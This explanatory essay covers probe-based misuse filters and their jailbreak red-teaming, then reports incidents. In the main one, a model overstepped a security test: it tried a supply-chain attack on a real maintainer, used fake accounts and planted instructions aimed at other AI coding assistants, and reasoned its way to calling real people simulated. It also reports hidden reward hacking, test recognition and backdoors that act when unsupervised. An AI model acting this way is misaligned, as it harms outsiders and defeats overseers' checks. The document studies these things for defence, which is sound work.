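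Anthropic first built a cascade from two text classifiers. The first processed all traffic, used about a third as much compute per input as the second, and passed on about 10% of traffic. The average compute was therefore roughly 0.33 + 0.10 = 0.43 times that of running the second classifier on everything, and the first classifier accounted for more than three-quarters of that. Anthropic then replaced the first classifier with a probe that uses almost no compute and passes on about 5.5% of traffic. This reduced the average to about 0.055, roughly an eighth of the earlier figure.

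A cascade also lets the low-compute detector be oversensitive, since the people it flags get a second check instead of a refusal. But an attacker who gets past it never reaches the high-compute detector. A 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes did slightly better than its strongest classifier alone, apparently because the two detectors made different mistakes and the low-compute one screened out some false alarms. They warned that this advantage might disappear if attackers could find reliable ways past the low-compute detector, and nobody had yet tried to attack their probes directly.

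### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic calls its filters Constitutional Classifiers because it trains them on examples generated from a "constitution", a set of written rules about what the model may help with. The rules allow help with college chemistry homework, for instance, but not with making chemical weapons. According to Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the first generation cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It also required 23.7% more computation and raised the refusal rate for harmless queries by 0.38 percentage points.

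Further testing revealed attacks that evaded filters that examined the user's message and the model's reply separately. These attacks also made the model perform worse. Claude Opus 4's score on a hard science exam fell from 74% to 32% under one attack and to 49% under another. But the drop varied so much that someone could probably find an attack that reduced performance less.

Anthropic responded with an "exchange classifier", which reads the reply together with the message that prompted it, and then built the two cascades. Cunningham and colleagues tested each version by offering rewards of up to $35,000 to people who could break it. Participants had to find a single method of getting detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A method counted as a high-risk vulnerability if, on more than five of the questions, it produced answers that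 scored at least half as high for detail as an unguarded model's.

| Version | Computing cost (previous generation = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities | Red-team queries | Vulnerabilities per 1,000 queries | Share of production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous generation | 100 | 13 | 695,000 | 0.0187 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 2 | 226,000 | 0.0089 | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8 | 5 | 569,000 | 0.0088 | 0.036% |
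| Cascade with a probe | 3.5 | 1 | 198,000 | 0.0051 | 0.050% |

The cost fell substantially. Anthropic says the final version would add about 1% to the cost of serving Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain. If the final version were as easy to break as the cascade of two text classifiers, 198,000 queries would turn up 1.7 vulnerabilities on average, and the chance of finding at most one would be 48%. Even at the previous generation's rate, that chance would be about 12%. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the rewards and replaced half of the questions partway through the series, so the rates aren't strictly comparable. The results do suggest that adding the probe let Anthropic run its filter with about an eighth of the compute without noticeably weakening it.

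Most of the improvement in refusal rates seems to have come from better text classifiers, before Anthropic added the probe. Anthropic describes the fall from 0.38% to 0.05% as an 87% drop. But in the comparison above, the previous generation refused only 0.073% of traffic, and the two versions between it and the final one both refused less than the final one does.

The 0.05% figure comes from a month-long shadow deployment on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic, beginning on 1 December 2025, in which the filter scored conversations alongside the existing safeguards. The figure shows how often the filter would interrupt users, but not how many harmful requests it would miss, because nobody had a list of the harmful requests in that traffic.

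Red-teamers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version and found no universal jailbreak, defined here as one that gets the model to answer all eight questions in at least half the detail an unguarded model would give. The one high-risk vulnerability took 30 hours to find. This record may guarantee little, because someone could still find a universal jailbreak for the final version, as happened with the cascade of two text classifiers. According to a footnote, participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the cascade, but experts outside the programme did, with substantial effort and automated tools.

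According to another footnote, the tests that compared probes with text classifiers on recorded jailbreaks counted an attack as stopped if the detector raised an alarm at any point in the reply. An alarm near the end counted even though the attacker might already have received something useful, so the true success rate of attacks may be higher than reported.

Some of the jailbreaks Anthropic found during development exploited bugs in the surrounding software. If a configuration error keeps part of a conversation from reaching a filter, the filter will miss any misuse there, however accurate it is. Engineers can find and fix such errors without knowing how the model works.

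### Different mistakes

The best evidence that probes improve misuse detection comes from combining them with text classifiers. Cunningham and colleagues compared detectors on about 7,000 recorded red-team exchanges, with each detector set to refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a public collection of ordinary chatbot conversations. On its own, the probe stopped more attacks than the smaller of two text classifiers and almost as many as the larger, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The probe and the larger classifier together worked much better than either alone, while combining the two text classifiers brought only a modest gain.

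The probe's scores were also less closely correlated with the text classifiers' scores than those were with each other. This is the kind of independence that Nanda hoped for when he argued for combining imperfect methods. The final version uses it by adding the two scores for every exchange that the probe passes on:

z<sub>final</sub> = 0.55 × z<sub>probe</sub> + 0.45 × z<sub>classifier</sub>

If the probe gives +3 and the text classifier gives −1, the combined score is +1.2, so strong evidence from the activations can outweigh mild doubt from the text. The text classifier can also outweigh the probe, which is useful because the probe wrongly flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

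The comparison doesn't establish that the extra information is available only inside the model. The probe read the activations of Claude Sonnet 4, while the text classifiers were smaller models, so the probe may have caught different attacks because it drew on a more capable model. Cunningham and colleagues used a text classifier based on Claude Sonnet 4 to label the probe's training data, but they didn't include it in this comparison. The 2025 study did test a text classifier as large as the guarded model, and it detected harmful requests better than any of the probes.

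### Long prompts and the Gemini probes

Google DeepMind has put probes into Gemini, its main family of models, to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because a defender checking a program for weaknesses may ask much the same questions as an attacker. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes the research that informed the deployment. The researchers trained probes on 3,175 examples, nearly all short, and tested them on material that differed from the training data in several ways.

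Long prompts caused the worst failure. Gemini accepts prompts of up to about a million tokens, so an attacker can place a short harmful request next to several large collections of harmless code. A simple linear probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of such attacks because so few of the tokens were harmful. For example, if 100 harmful tokens score +5 and 900,000 harmless ones score −3, the average is −3.00 to two decimal places.

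Taking the highest score anywhere in the prompt solves this problem but creates another, because a long harmless prompt offers hundreds of thousands of chances for a false alarm. Kramár and colleagues tried several designs between these extremes:

| Detector | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Attacks over several turns missed | Attacks disguised by another model missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
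| Linear probe, average of whole prompt | 99.1% | 0.5% | 63.3% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest running average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 5.4% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe | 87.9% | 0.0% | 35.9% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 29.3% | 35.5% |
| Rolling-window attention probe | 3.0% | 1.2% | 26.3% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 13.5% | 20.7% |

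An attention probe learns which tokens to weigh most heavily, but one trained on short prompts still missed most long attacks. Training it on long prompts worked but cost 22 times as much, because the activations for those prompts don't fit in the training chips' memory.

Kramár and colleagues wanted a design that would cope with long prompts after seeing only short ones. In one, which they call MultiMax, a small network first transforms the activations at each token *j* into a list **y**<sub>j</sub>. Several detectors, or heads, then look for different signs of an attack, and the probe adds up each head's highest score:

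f = Σ<sub>h</sub> max<sub>j</sub> (**v**<sub>h</sub>·**y**<sub>j</sub>)

When a probe uses the maximum score in a prompt, harmless text can't dilute that score. One version of this probe missed only 0.4% of long attacks but flagged 7.8% of long harmless prompts. The design selected for further experiments takes a weighted average within each stretch of ten tokens and then uses the highest-scoring stretch. This resembles Anthropic's averaging over 16 tokens, and it kept both kinds of error low on long prompts.

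No detector was best on every test. The probe did much worse on attacks that unfold over several turns or that another model has disguised. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which read the text, missed about half as many of these attacks, but it flagged 14% of harmless security questions, compared with 7% for the probe.

The cascade combines the strengths of the probe and Gemini 2.5 Flash by using two thresholds. It allows prompts that the probe scores below the lower threshold, flags those above the upper one, and sends the rest to Flash for a decision. The version with the lowest error sent about 8% of prompts to Flash, although an appendix gives the figure as about 3%. Another setting had a lower error than Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. Most of the error bars overlap, so the small differences in accuracy could be due to chance, but chance can't explain the much larger saving in cost.

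Kramár and colleagues also considered choosing randomly between two threshold settings, which would let a company match its budget exactly. They point out that an attacker could exploit this by sending the same request repeatedly until it got through by chance.

Google's researchers admit that their techniques "do not significantly reduce the success rate of adaptive adversarial attacks", in which the attacker adjusts to the defence, and cite recent work suggesting that doing so may be impossible. Anthropic is more optimistic. It compares what a probe picks up to a model's gut intuitions and says that attackers find a model's internal representations much harder to manipulate than its final output. The two companies tested different things. Anthropic's probe covers weapons and follows the reply as the model writes it, while Google's study covers cyberattacks and looks only at the prompt.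 Even so, Google's results count against the idea that reading activations makes a detector hard to fool in general. Google's selected probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks, while the text-reading model missed 21%.

### What a single flag is worth

A refusal rate of 0.05% sounds tiny, but most of the resulting flags may still be wrong. Suppose a service handles ten million exchanges. The filter would flag

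10,000,000 × 0.0005 = 5,000

of them. If ten of the ten million exchanges are truly harmful and the filter catches every one, only one flag in 500 is right. If it catches five, the figure is one in 1,000. For half of the flags to be right, it would have to catch all ten and flag no more than ten harmless exchanges, which is a false positive rate of about one in a million.

The choice of ten is only an illustration, but the developers also expect harmful requests to be very rare. When setting their thresholds, Kramár and colleagues weighted a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. Their selected probe still flagged 0.7% of ordinary coding prompts in the test, which would mean 70,000 flags in ten million such prompts. The cascade can reduce that number, since Flash rechecks the doubtful cases.

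AUROC, the usual measure of a detector, can hide poor performance at low false positive rates because it averages over all rates, including ones no product could tolerate. Cunningham and colleagues (2025) therefore used a version that covers only rates from 0.1% to 10% and gives more weight to the lower ones. Even 0.1% is twice the rate at which Anthropic's final filter flagged real traffic.

Whether it is acceptable for 499 of every 500 flags to be wrong depends on what happens after a flag. A student whose question about bacteria is blocked can rephrase it, so the harm is small, and blocking ten requests for help with a weapon could easily justify that harm. The same evidence would be far too weak to justify banning an account or calling the police.

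Repeated flags are more informative than a single flag. When Cunningham and colleagues counted red-team queries, they included only people who had more than 5% of their queries refused, a hundred times the rate in ordinary traffic. This is a sensible way to pick out people trying to break a filter, but one person can also cause many false alarms. A microbiologist who asks about pathogens all day may trigger the filter repeatedly for the same innocent reason, and a probe that is oversensitive to science would make this worse.

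### Whether probes count as interpretability

Anthropic says its probes build on its interpretability research. The probes work because a model's activations contain a signal of harmful content that a simple formula can detect, which is a discovery about how models represent what they read. Researchers need white-box access to use this signal. A company that rents a model through an interface can filter its text but can't attach a probe, and anyone who downloads a model's weights can run it without the developer's probe.

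But a probe doesn't explain what it detects. In the 46-layer example, the list **v** contains about 188,000 learned numbers, and nobody has to interpret them to use the probe. Anthropic's team chose the number of layers and the 16-token average because they performed best in tests, much as an engineer would tune any other classifier.

Kramár and colleagues at Google used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model repeatedly rewrites a program and keeps the best versions, to try about 2,500 probe designs. The final design performed about as well as the best one the researchers had made themselves. Late in the search, the programs contained comments about ideas such as "Holographic Attention". The researchers found these comments hard to understand and attributed them to a prompt that had asked for crazy ideas. A company could therefore use a probe whose design is hard to explain to detect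 misuse of a model that is itself opaque.

Understanding did help in one respect, because once the researchers realised that averaging diluted the signal in long prompts, they knew what kind of design to try. But they understood only the detector's arithmetic, and learned nothing from it about how Gemini represents an attack.

The 2025 study by Cunningham and colleagues gives the clearest indication of how useful access to activations is. Their best linear probes performed about as well as a separate text classifier 2% of the size of the guarded model. They also retrained only the guarded model's last layer as a detector, which by an illustrative estimate used about 4% of the compute needed to run the model. This detector slightly outperformed a separate classifier that used 25%. A full-sized text classifier performed best. On this evidence, a company with enough compute to run every conversation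 through a second copy of its best model would gain little from probes alone, though combining probes with that classifier might still help.

The saving matters for security because no company is likely to pay that much to screen ordinary traffic. A filter that adds 1% to the bill can run on every exchange, and the company can spend what it saves on closer inspection of the few that look suspicious. The deployed systems are therefore evidence for giving defenders access to activations, but much weaker evidence that defenders need to understand the activations.

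### Holding back models until the filters improve

The 0.05% refusal rate was for a filter aimed at chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic's newer models also have filters against cyberattacks, and these have caught harmless requests too. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), published in June, announced one model in two forms. Fable was for everyone and had stricter safeguards, while Mythos was for a small group of approved organisations. When Fable's safeguards caught a query, an older model answered it instead. Anthropic had set these safeguards cautiously and said only that they triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. This figure can't be compared directly with the 0.05% because it is an upper limit and a session can contain many exchanges.

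Over the following months, Anthropic both loosened and tightened the filters. After Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak, the US government imposed export controls that took both models off the market for almost three weeks. Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, reported that Fable returned on 1 July with a new classifier that blocked the technique in more than 99% of cases. Anthropic admitted that the classifier also flagged more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging.

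In August, Anthropic began blocking about 85% fewer biology requests to reduce false alarms, according to *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026). The company still barred work in fields such as virology and toxicology that could serve both medicine and weapons.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the next version, Fable 5.1, reports fewer false alarms than Fable 5 had at launch. But because the new model was better at hacking, Anthropic kept a wider safety margin and accepted that its classifiers would keep blocking some harmless uses. A developer that can't precisely separate attackers from defenders has to choose between blocking more defenders and missing more attackers, and the harm from missing an attacker grows with the model's abilities.

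By November, the filters had become a condition for selling the most capable models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) says that the company can offer Fable to all users because of its safeguards. Three weeks later, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve its misuse classifiers. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him as saying the classifiers were "not yet at the standard that we believe more capable models require".

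The statement shows that Anthropic, one of the companies with the most experience of probes, didn't trust its filters to keep pace with its models. It is unclear from the statement whether the classifiers missed too many attacks or raised too many false alarms, or whether the weakness was in the probes or the text classifiers. Anthropic's immediate response was to limit who could use the models, which protects against misuse even if no one can explain why a filter fails.

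Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the risk of misuse depends on the safeguards developers put in place and how they test them. He mentions looking inside a model only in connection with losing control of it. A year and a half earlier, in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, he had hoped that looking inside models might let developers systematically block all jailbreaks.

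## What defenders have found in real models and real incidents

In the summer of 2026, AI models from several developers broke into real computer systems, or tried to, while taking security tests. Nobody had planted this behaviour, so the incidents show how defenders discover and explain a fault they didn't create.

### The attack on a software maintainer

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave Mythos 5, Anthropic's restricted model, a capture-the-flag challenge, which involves retrieving protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), AISI had deliberately given the model internet access and switched off the cyber safeguards used on Anthropic's general-release models. In nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 went beyond the scope of the test and took actions that affected real people and organisations.

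In the worst run, Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack, which hides malicious code in software that others will install. The model chose an open-source project unrelated to the test and submitted a malicious change. It then created several fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into approving it, and tried to trick other AI coding assistants with planted instructions. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the maintainer refused and that AISI found no resulting harm. *Mythos 5 Ignored Real-World Harm in July Attack* (Arghire, 2026) describes the model's conduct as severe overreach and dishonesty.

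Ordinary network monitoring exposed the attack. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, on 28 July the institute's security team noticed unusual data transfers leaving its research systems and traced them to the agents under test. The same monitoring could have caught a human intruder, and it required no knowledge of how Mythos 5 works. The institute has since searched about 40,000 older transcripts for similar behaviour and is building real-time monitoring into its tests.

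Anthropic searched transcripts and found four incidents in which Claude had gained unauthorised access to somebody's real system during a security test. The test instructions said there was no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the first search covered about 141,000 transcripts and found three of the incidents. It missed a set of transcripts that also turned out to involve internet access. Staff noticed these in August, while collecting material for an outside investigator, and found the fourth incident, from January.

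Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts in two stages. A first scan looked for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and flagged 9.2 million transcripts, or about 1.9%. Claude reviewed those and found the same four incidents, with no others as serious. As with deployed misuse filters that work in stages, the second stage can't catch anything the first one misses. Internet access gave the first scan a reliable sign of break-ins over the internet, but a model that quietly gave bad advice would leave no such sign.

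The fourth incident went unnoticed for about seven months because Anthropic hadn't searched the right transcripts. Better interpretability tools wouldn't have helped, since nobody would have used them on those runs either.

### Why Mythos 5 attacked

Finding out what the model did was much easier than finding out why. During the test, Mythos 5 referred to the people it was attacking as "personas", as if they were part of the exercise. In August, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that AISI wasn't yet sure when the agent understood that its actions were real.

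Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, tried to answer this by replaying the incident. A model on a long task runs out of room for its own transcript, so the software periodically replaces the transcript with a summary, and the model continues from there. The AISI researchers used this summary to change what the model knew:

1. They took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code, and removed wording that misleadingly described real people as simulated.
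2. They added up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person unrelated to the test and that the internet was real.
3. In one set of runs, the model continued its task for up to 50 turns, with a simulator supplying the results of its actions.
4. In another set, they asked the model directly about the maintainer and about what the test allowed.

With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But with all 16, it still continued the attack in every one of 25 runs. By the same reasoning as for clean test records, its true rate of attack was, with 95% confidence, at least

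0.05<sup>1/25</sup> ≈ 0.89

The researchers then added a section to the summary with an explicit instruction not to attack. The model still attacked in three of 25 runs.

This test is causal, although it uses nothing from inside the model. Only the summary changes between versions, so the experiment measures how much the added information affects the model's behaviour. It rules out the most innocent explanation, that Mythos 5 attacked because it had too little evidence that the maintainer was real.

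Six of the seven models in the main comparison often attacked in situations where they said, when asked, that an attack would harm real people. The exception, Claude Opus 5.5, never attacked. The result depends partly on how the question was worded. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap between answers and behaviour was clear in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5, but slight or absent in the others.

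Järviniemi and colleagues also studied the arguments Mythos 5 gave for calling the maintainer simulated. In 90% of its answers it cited a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project, although many human programmers keep one. In 12% it treated the date, 2026, as a sign that the environment was artificial. The researchers listed 15 types of invalid argument, all supporting the conclusion that the maintainer wasn't real. Mythos 5 used them more often than less capable Anthropic models did, so lack of ability doesn't explain the errors. The researchers call this "motivated reasoning" and think the bias is probably towards completing the assigned task.

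The pattern fits that explanation, but it also fits a simpler one, that the model is too ready to call things simulated whether or not this helps it. Both biases lead to the same mistakes in this incident. Researchers could separate them by setting a task that the model is allowed to complete only if its target is real. A model biased towards finishing the task should then find bad reasons to call the target real.

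Even a clean result on that test would not show what happened inside Mythos 5 during the attack. The model may have represented the maintainer as a real person and attacked regardless. It may have represented the maintainer as simulated and reached the correct conclusion only when questioned. Or whether the maintainer was real may have had little effect on its computations. Across the models, only 11 to 57% of the runs that ended in an attack contained any written reasoning about real-world harm.

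The researchers acknowledge that they relied heavily on the model's written reasoning and its answers to questions, and that it is unclear how to verify either. Measuring the model's internal activations could supply evidence that doesn't depend on what the model writes. For instance, researchers could train a probe to distinguish passages about real people from passages about fictional ones, then apply it to the activations recorded during the attack. They would still have to show that the probe worked during a hacking task, for which there are no labelled examples.

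Järviniemi and colleagues suspect that training favoured models whose reasoning reaches whatever conclusion lets them finish a task. They call their evidence indirect because they lacked information about how Anthropic had trained the model. Anthropic could test the idea by changing the training and rerunning the replay. This would require training records and a lot of computing power, but not an explanation of how the network works.

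### Whether newer models improved or recognised the test

The AISI researchers also built 100 simulated hacking challenges to see how common the behaviour was. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider in 60% of runs, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did so in 32%. Opus 5 did so in 1%, Mythos 5.1 in 0.3%, and Opus 5.5 in none.

Anthropic's newer models did better on these measures, but they also suspected much more often that they were in a test of alignment, meaning whether a model acts as its developers intend. Mythos 5 raised this possibility in only 2% of its runs. A model may behave well in a test because training has improved it, or because it recognises the test. According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and AISI disagree about which explains the improvement. The AISI researchers say they can't confidently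 attribute it to better alignment.

The researchers measured the models' suspicions by reading their reasoning and asking them afterwards what the test was for. Those methods can only count suspicions. Activation steering, which Anthropic used for this purpose on an earlier Claude Sonnet model, could at least weaken them. If Opus 5.5 were steered into treating the challenges as ordinary work and still never attacked, that would suggest training explains more of its restraint. If it began to attack, its good record would be much weaker evidence of safety. The researchers would also need to push the activations by the same amount in unrelated directions as a control, because any large disturbance might make a model behave worse.

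This is probably the best case for looking inside a real model. The defender has a specific question that the model's behaviour can't answer, and can test the suspected cause by changing it inside the model and observing what follows.

Outside tests may also become harder to interpret. In the same 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly wrote in 89% of its runs that the results of its actions were fabricated, so the researchers left the model out of their main analysis of the incident. They are working on more realistic simulations, but a more capable model may find new flaws in them.

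Shone and Dunlap examined the neurons of models that had supposedly forgotten dangerous knowledge and found that the knowledge was still there. But further training, of the kind that exposed the models built to sandbag, might also have shown this.

Defenders can also learn from why the models held back in the challenges. Opus 5 mostly stopped because it judged the attack harmful or out of scope, whereas Mythos 5 mostly stopped because it hit a practical obstacle. In one run, Mythos 5 gave up on creating an account when it couldn't solve a captcha, a puzzle websites use to block automated visitors. Such obstacles can stop a model that hasn't refused the attack, but they may become less effective as models improve.

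### Written reasoning as a substitute for looking inside

Järviniemi and colleagues say that the models' written reasoning was crucial to understanding the incident. Written reasoning is much easier to use than activations because anyone can read it without guessing what a feature means. If defenders could trust it, they might not need interpretability for many investigations.

A model's reasoning may be false in a way that makes its behaviour look acceptable. In Anthropic's own incident with Mythos 5, the company's monitor, which reviews transcripts after the fact, would probably not have raised an alarm because the model's reasoning presented its actions as legitimate. An automated monitor that has only the transcript may miss a mistake that a reader who already knows the target is real can see.

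A monitor also cannot dismiss bad behaviour whenever a model writes that it is in a simulation. OpenAI found such statements in 0.76% of the traffic from its internal use of a model, where the work was real. The AISI researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence of a fault, even when the model has written that nothing is real.

Training can also make a model's written reasoning less informative. Google discovered this in a small training run that accidentally applied a penalty for reward hacking to the model's written reasoning. Reward hacking means earning a high score without properly doing the task, for example by writing code that passes the tests but doesn't solve the problem.

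Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), reports that over the course of training, words related to hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features of its solutions associated with hacking became 26% more common. The share of hacks that the model's reasoning didn't mention rose from 11.2% at the start of training to 36.4% by the end.

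An illustration shows how misleading this could be. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the number rose in line with the suspicious features in its solutions, to 126. The count of unmentioned shortcuts would go from

100 × 0.112 ≈ 11 to 126 × 0.364 ≈ 46

and the count of openly discussed ones would go from about 89 to about 80. A developer who only read the reasoning would see a modest improvement, although the model was taking a quarter more shortcuts and hiding four times as many. The real numbers may differ, since a suspicious feature isn't proof of a hack.

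In Google's comparison run, where the penalty couldn't affect the reasoning, mentions of hacking stayed roughly constant. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the decline. The training run was small and didn't contribute to any product, so the size of the effect in a commercial model is unknown. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) gives the result as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

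Google's researchers detected the silent hacks by examining the model's solutions, without needing its activations. This works when a shortcut leaves a trace in the solution, as it often does in code. It would work less well for detecting a motive, such as favouring one customer over another, because the motive might not show in any single answer.

Some models can also control what they write in their reasoning. Cheng notes that Gemini 3.1 Pro scores higher on this than all current models, and that nobody knew this when Google released the model because the benchmark didn't exist yet. Anyone who relied on the model's reasoning as evidence was making an assumption they couldn't check, though the score doesn't show that the model ever used this ability to hide anything.

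Developers should therefore investigate when a model's written reasoning includes a plan to cheat, but the absence of such a plan is only weak evidence that the model won't cheat. How weak depends on how the model was trained.

### Known attacks on models and their suppliers

The incidents described so far involved models that misbehaved without being sabotaged. Attackers have also deliberately targeted AI systems. Researchers have studied backdoors, but Reese and colleagues write in their January 2026 survey of threats that "hidden triggers are not currently being seen in the wild". Most publicly known cases of poisoned models are academic demonstrations or fairly simple attempts.

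In the PoisonGPT demonstration, researchers showed how an attacker could get people to download a tampered model by publishing it under a name resembling a trusted supplier's. The danger was in the model's weights, but users could avoid the model by checking who had published it.

Criminals have put ordinary malicious code into model files on public sites. This code does its harm by running on the victim's computer, so the model needs no hidden trigger. Security software can look for such code much as it looks for other malware. Spammers have also tried to gradually shift the boundary of Gmail's spam filter so that it accepts messages it used to block.

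Attackers could tamper with training data too. Some large datasets consist of files hosted on many separate websites, whose addresses sometimes expire. Security researcher Will Pearce pointed out at a 2023 conference that anyone could buy an expired address and replace the files there, and developers might then download the replacements. A developer can guard against this by recording a checksum for each file, a short code that changes if the file does. The developer doesn't need to know how the altered data would affect a model.

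Researchers at the security company Wiz found configuration errors in cloud AI platforms run by SAP and Hugging Face that exposed customers' private models and data. An intruder with this access might have been able to alter a model. Wiz was looking for weaknesses so the companies could fix them, and the fixes involved permissions and isolation between customers.

Insiders already have access to the systems they might steal from or sabotage. Former employees of Tesla, Google and Yahoo have been accused of taking valuable code or trade secrets. The case closest to sabotage is at ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, where an intern allegedly disrupted a model's training by altering code. Little is known about the incident, but a reviewer could read the alleged code changes, unlike a backdoor in a network's weights.

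Reese and colleagues also describe a demonstration in which researchers built an agent that first infers whether a person is supervising it, for instance from the settings it is running under, and acts maliciously only if it concludes that nobody is. Opacity would matter a great deal here because the logic is in the model's parameters, whereas a programmer who wrote it in ordinary code would leave lines for a reviewer to find. The trigger is the model's own inference, and current scanners are least prepared for this kind of situational trigger.

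### How often opacity caused the harm

In the documented attacks on suppliers, opacity was rarely the reason an attacker succeeded. The attackers and researchers used false names, readable malicious code, weak permissions or legitimate access. A company could have stopped most of these attacks with existing security practices, whether or not its models were transparent.

The summer's incidents are harder to classify. In each, the model could reach real systems only because it had an open internet connection. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) notes that this connection was a mistake in Anthropic's four cases and deliberate in AISI's. But the connection doesn't explain why the models attacked people outside the test, which nobody had predicted. Opacity contributed because a developer who could read the tendency in the network would have had a warning.

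The warning might not have changed anything. AISI was testing the model partly to find out how dangerous it was, and deliberately gave it internet access. A developer who learns that a model sometimes attacks strangers can restrict it, retrain it or keep it off the internet, whether the discovery came from testing or from the weights.

The record is also biased towards faults that outside methods can detect. A backdoor that has never fired leaves nothing for network alarms, transcripts or malware scanners to reveal, and the TrojAI detectors could easily have missed one. So the lack of documented cases could mean that attackers haven't tried this or that defenders have failed to notice it.

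The first explanation is plausible for now because planting a backdoor takes skill, the attacker has to get someone to adopt the model, and a stolen password or ordinary malware often achieves the same thing faster. This would change if companies blocked the easier attacks or began to trust models with decisions that attackers badly wanted to control. Reese and colleagues expect the incentive to plant hidden backdoors to grow. Defenders can reasonably spend more on permissions and monitoring than on backdoor scanners today, even though backdoors may become more common.

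### What outside assessors can see

AISI was able to investigate Mythos 5 closely because it had unusual access. Its researchers read the full written reasoning of every model they studied and could run the models with cyber filters off. A small group at AISI and Anthropic also worked from unredacted transcripts of the incident. Most outside evaluators have had less access. According to GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, they have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although many of the risks depend on how developers use and supervise their models internally.

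Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) bases the same argument on an incident in which OpenAI's models hacked Hugging Face. The incident happened well before the models were finished, so an evaluator given only the final version couldn't have caught it. Apollo, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, wants evaluators to have the same access as employees. It has an interest in the outcome because it hopes to do this work.

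Developers began to grant more access in the autumn. Anthropic agreed to let METR, a non-profit evaluator, investigate its four incidents for an initial eight weeks. Anthropic says METR can read transcripts from outside the period of the incidents and interview employees, who may share confidential information. In October, Anthropic also gave six METR staff access similar to an employee's. The company can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions.

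In November, OpenAI signed agreements with the assessors Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, where Cammarata works. Six Apollo staff will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026). They will examine whether training encourages models to subvert their developers' control, whether tests can elicit this behavior, whether it occurs when OpenAI uses the models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project to judge how well OpenAI's own tests capture deception, manipulation and reward hacking.

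In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators in September. Each of the four assessors works within an agreed scope, and OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays in publication. Apollo has at least secured the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work publicly, so readers of its reports should be able to tell what it could not examine.

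Much of this access is what Casper and colleagues call outside-the-box access, which lets assessors see internal tests, transcripts and procedures, and question the people responsible. It suits the incidents described here, which came to light through such records. GovAI recommends that assessments start with how the company monitors the agents inside it, what permissions those agents have, and how well its models are aligned. It also recommends that the work be continuous, with detailed reports at least every three months. Only assessing alignment is likely to require much study of a model's internals, and even there an assessor could begin with the developer's own test results.

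The answers for the main cases are as follows:

| What defenders found | What exposed it | Was looking inside the model necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 attacked a real software maintainer | Unusual data transfers, then transcripts | Not to find it; internal evidence might help explain it |
| Claude models entered real systems in four of Anthropic's incidents | Searches of transcripts | No |
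| Newer Claude models attacked less but suspected a test more often | Simulated challenges and written reasoning | Not to find it; steering could help separate the two explanations |
| Models trained to forget dangerous knowledge still held it | Study of individual neurons | It explained the hiding; further training might also have exposed it |
| A Google model took more shortcuts and mentioned fewer | Comparison of its solutions with its reasoning | No |
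| Public model files contained malicious code | Discovery of the code on public model sites | No, because the harm was in readable code |
| AI platforms exposed customers' private models | Security research by Wiz | No |
| No documented backdoor with a hidden trigger in public use by January 2026 | Survey of known threats and scans of public models | Possibly, since a dormant backdoor may leave no outside trace |
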